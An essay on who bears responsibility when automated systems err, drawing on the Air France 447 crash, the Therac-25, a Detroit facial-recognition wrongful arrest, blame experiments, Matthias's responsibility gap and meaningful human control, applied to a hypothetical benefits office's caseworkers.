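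The plane's design made their job harder. One pilot pushed his stick forward while the other pulled his back, and neither could feel what the other was doing. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane.

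Elish found that American news coverage nevertheless concentrated on the pilots. Certification rules encourage this focus because they treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so any failure after that can only be the pilot's.

The pilots were not the only ones blamed for the 2009 Paris-Rio crash. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and found them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). It fined each company €225,000, the maximum. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) notes that a lower court had cleared both in 2023. Both companies said they would appeal the convictions, Newsday (2026) reports.

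The court's wording goes further than Elish. She thinks the pilots should initially have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall, so they were not simply scapegoats. She also says moral crumple zones do not always form. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had spent months on it before the story became public.

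### The wrongful arrest in Detroit

Green describes a similar shift of blame after Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief later said on television that facial recognition had not failed and that "what failed was a horrible investigation". By then the police had disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

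The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. This supports some of his criticism. If the investigators knew how unreliable the matches were, they should have looked for independent evidence before arresting anyone.

But it counts against the chief as well. Police leaders chose to use the system in the American city with the largest share of Black residents, although such software was known to be less accurate on Black faces and many people opposed its use. Green argues that the chief and the vendors were therefore more responsible than the investigators, and he wants governments to ban police facial recognition altogether. Even if one rejects the ban, the chief's defence is mistaken, because a bad investigation does not show that the technology worked, and the detective's fault does not excuse whoever gave him such an unreliable tool.

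### How people divide blame

Experiments suggest that this pattern extends beyond companies and police chiefs defending themselves. In a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues, participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

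A reviewer who misses an AI error is in the second situation, because the software was wrong and she failed to correct it. The participants did blame a machine that erred alone, so they were not simply unwilling to blame machines.

Niek Beckers and colleagues tested in 2022 whether people make allowances for how hard the human's job is. Their participants mainly blamed the driver when a partially automated car crashed, even though they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. Both studies used short descriptions of car crashes, so people might judge a caseworker or a doctor differently. Neither study shows how people should assign blame. But managers, journalists and jurors probably have the same tendencies as the participants, so an office can expect its reviewers to get more blame than their control over the software justifies.

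### Accepting a duty to check

The best defense of the common view is that professionals agree to check things, and are paid and trusted partly because they do. In the United States, the pilot in command is directly responsible for operating the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the autopilot does. A lawyer who signs a filing vouches for its citations. Naming a responsible person also gives victims someone to hold to account. Elish accepts part of this, writing that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable because machines cannot answer to society in the same way. But she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and not the designer's.

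Accepting a duty settles the matter only if the duty itself was reasonable. Porter and colleagues propose four criteria for this:

- The duty is clear.
- It suits the context.
- The person can carry it out with the abilities and support they have.
- It does not conflict with their other duties.

The lawyer's duty easily meets the criteria, because looking up a case takes minutes and no other duty prevents it. The first caseworker's duty fails the last two criteria, because nobody can check a claim in 30 seconds without the file, and she would fall behind on her target if she tried.

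The caseworker is not much help to the victim either. Her name is on the letter, but if he asks why she refused him, she can only tell him that the score was 87. Disciplining her might satisfy him for a while, but the office would keep the same software and the same target, so her replacement would refuse people like him too.

### Is anyone responsible?

If the caseworker is not to blame, it may seem that nobody is. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argued that machines that learn would make cases where nobody is to blame common. The argument is roughly as follows.

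1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. An ordinary machine gives someone control. The manual tells the operator what to expect, so she is responsible while the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not.
3. A machine that learns changes its behaviour during use, so neither of them can predict what it will do in a particular case.
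4. Often no human expert can supervise it, because it has more information, acts too fast or works where experts are unavailable or too expensive.
5. Society will not give up such machines.

It follows that some harms will occur for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. Matthias illustrates the second premise with a candle. If you use it properly and burn down your house, you are responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. For the third, he imagines a lift that keeps adjusting to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift's program has changed since it left the factory, and the manufacturer could not have foreseen this particular delay.

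In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias calls it the "trivial solution" to have an expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He adds that nobody would need the machine if an expert were always available. That claim is too strong, since hospitals now use AI alongside radiologists. But it holds in a weaker form, because a reviewer who repeats all the work knows enough to answer for the result but saves no time, and one who skips some of the work to save time knows less about the result.

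The third premise is also weaker for much current software than for the lift. If the benefits software stays the same between updates, the office can test each version before using it.

A more general answer is that whoever deploys a system they cannot predict is responsible for that choice. The office cannot know which claims the software will get wrong, but if the software is 98% accurate and will decide 50,000 claims, the office can expect about 1,000 errors. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because, as he correctly says, it does not guarantee against a particular error. But the office can decide without that guarantee whether 1,000 errors are acceptable, who is likely to suffer from them, and how those people can get them corrected.

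Matthias accepts that a manufacturer could be responsible for selling the lift without properly warning buyers of its dangers. He calls this a different point, but it seems to be the main one in the case of the benefits office.

Someone can be responsible for a choice without deserving blame for it. If the caseworkers used to make 2,500 errors in the same number of claims, the office may have been right to switch, and perhaps nobody deserves blame for refusing the man's claim. He should still get his money and an apology. There is still a responsibility gap for failures that no reasonable test would have revealed, but it is much smaller than the one Matthias describes.

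### Meaningful human control

Another approach is to design systems so that no responsibility gap arises. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) takes its central idea from the debate over autonomous weapons and sets two necessary conditions for such control. Under the first, tracking, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the second, tracing, its behaviour must lead back to at least one person involved in designing or operating it who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

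The first caseworker's signature satisfies neither condition. Suppose the man's file had contained a letter from his employer explaining his hours. The office wants to refuse only people who are not entitled to benefits, so a system that tracked the office's reasons would now approve him. But if the software does not use letters and the caseworker cannot open them, she signs the same refusal, and tracking fails. Tracing fails because the signature leads to someone who does not know how the software arrived at 87. The manager who set the threshold may know, but the refusal letter does not name him.

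The second caseworker can help with tracking, because she would read the letter and change the decision. But a system could also meet both conditions with nobody in the loop. The office could test the software on people with irregular hours, have it hold any claim that comes with an unread letter, and put a manager who understands the software in charge of it.

The two conditions help more with finding a system's faults than with deciding whether it is good enough. Most software tracks some reasons and misses others, and the conditions do not set a minimum standard. The people who run an office may also have competing reasons, such as paying claims quickly and preventing fraud.

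### Three rules for the benefits office

| Rule | The caseworker with 30 seconds | The caseworker who skipped the payslips |
|---|---|---|
| Blame the last person who could have intervened | She is to blame | She is to blame |
| Divide blame by control and knowledge | Mostly the office is to blame | She is to blame, and so is the office if it never tested the software |
| Make the office show beforehand that review works | The office should not have used this kind of review | The office may have been right to use it, but the rule leaves her blame undecided |

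Blaming the last person who could have intervened is quick and always identifies someone. It works well for lawyers' citations, because the lawyer can check them and has every reason to. It fails when an office controls the conditions under which its caseworkers review claims. If the office is never held responsible for missed errors, it can keep cutting the time caseworkers get for each claim and blame each new one it hires to sign letters.

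Dividing blame by control and knowledge, following Porter and colleagues' analysis, is the fairest of the three approaches. It also allows more than one party to be fully at fault. It could make ignorance an excuse, since an office that never tests its software will know less about the software's errors. Porter and colleagues avoid this by also counting what someone could reasonably have foreseen.

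Finding out who knew what is a harder problem, especially when the office holds the records. Knowledge may also be spread across several people. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that professionals' ability to oversee AI depends on their relationships with colleagues, developers and the people affected, and that AI may discourage them from asking colleagues for advice. If a caseworker has stopped asking colleagues and misses an error they might have helped her catch, it is difficult to say how much she is at fault.

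Green's rule applies before anyone is harmed. An agency would first have to justify in writing that the algorithm suits the decision. Green thinks an algorithm should have less influence the more a decision needs individual judgement. For example, reliable software might add up wages with little human involvement, but deciding whether a separated couple who share a house are still one household might need more human judgement.

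If the agency wants people and software to decide together, it would then have to show that this improves decisions. Green suggests running experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who will do the work, and monitoring the system after launch. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, much as city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

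This puts the burden on the people who choose the software and set the pace, but it has drawbacks. If the office decides 50,000 claims a year and the software would cut wrong refusals from 5% to 2% of claims, a six-month approval process would lead to 750 more wrong refusals. Caseworkers may be more careful in an experiment than in their daily work, and a council can approve a system that is unfair to an unpopular group. Green also wrote the proposal for government, so it would not cover a private employer that screens job applicants.

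The evidence from Green's rule would make it easier to divide the blame for a particular refusal, though the rule does not settle who is to blame. If the office's own trial had shown that caseworkers given 30 seconds catch 3% of the software's errors, the office could hardly argue later that the caseworker should have caught the error in this case.
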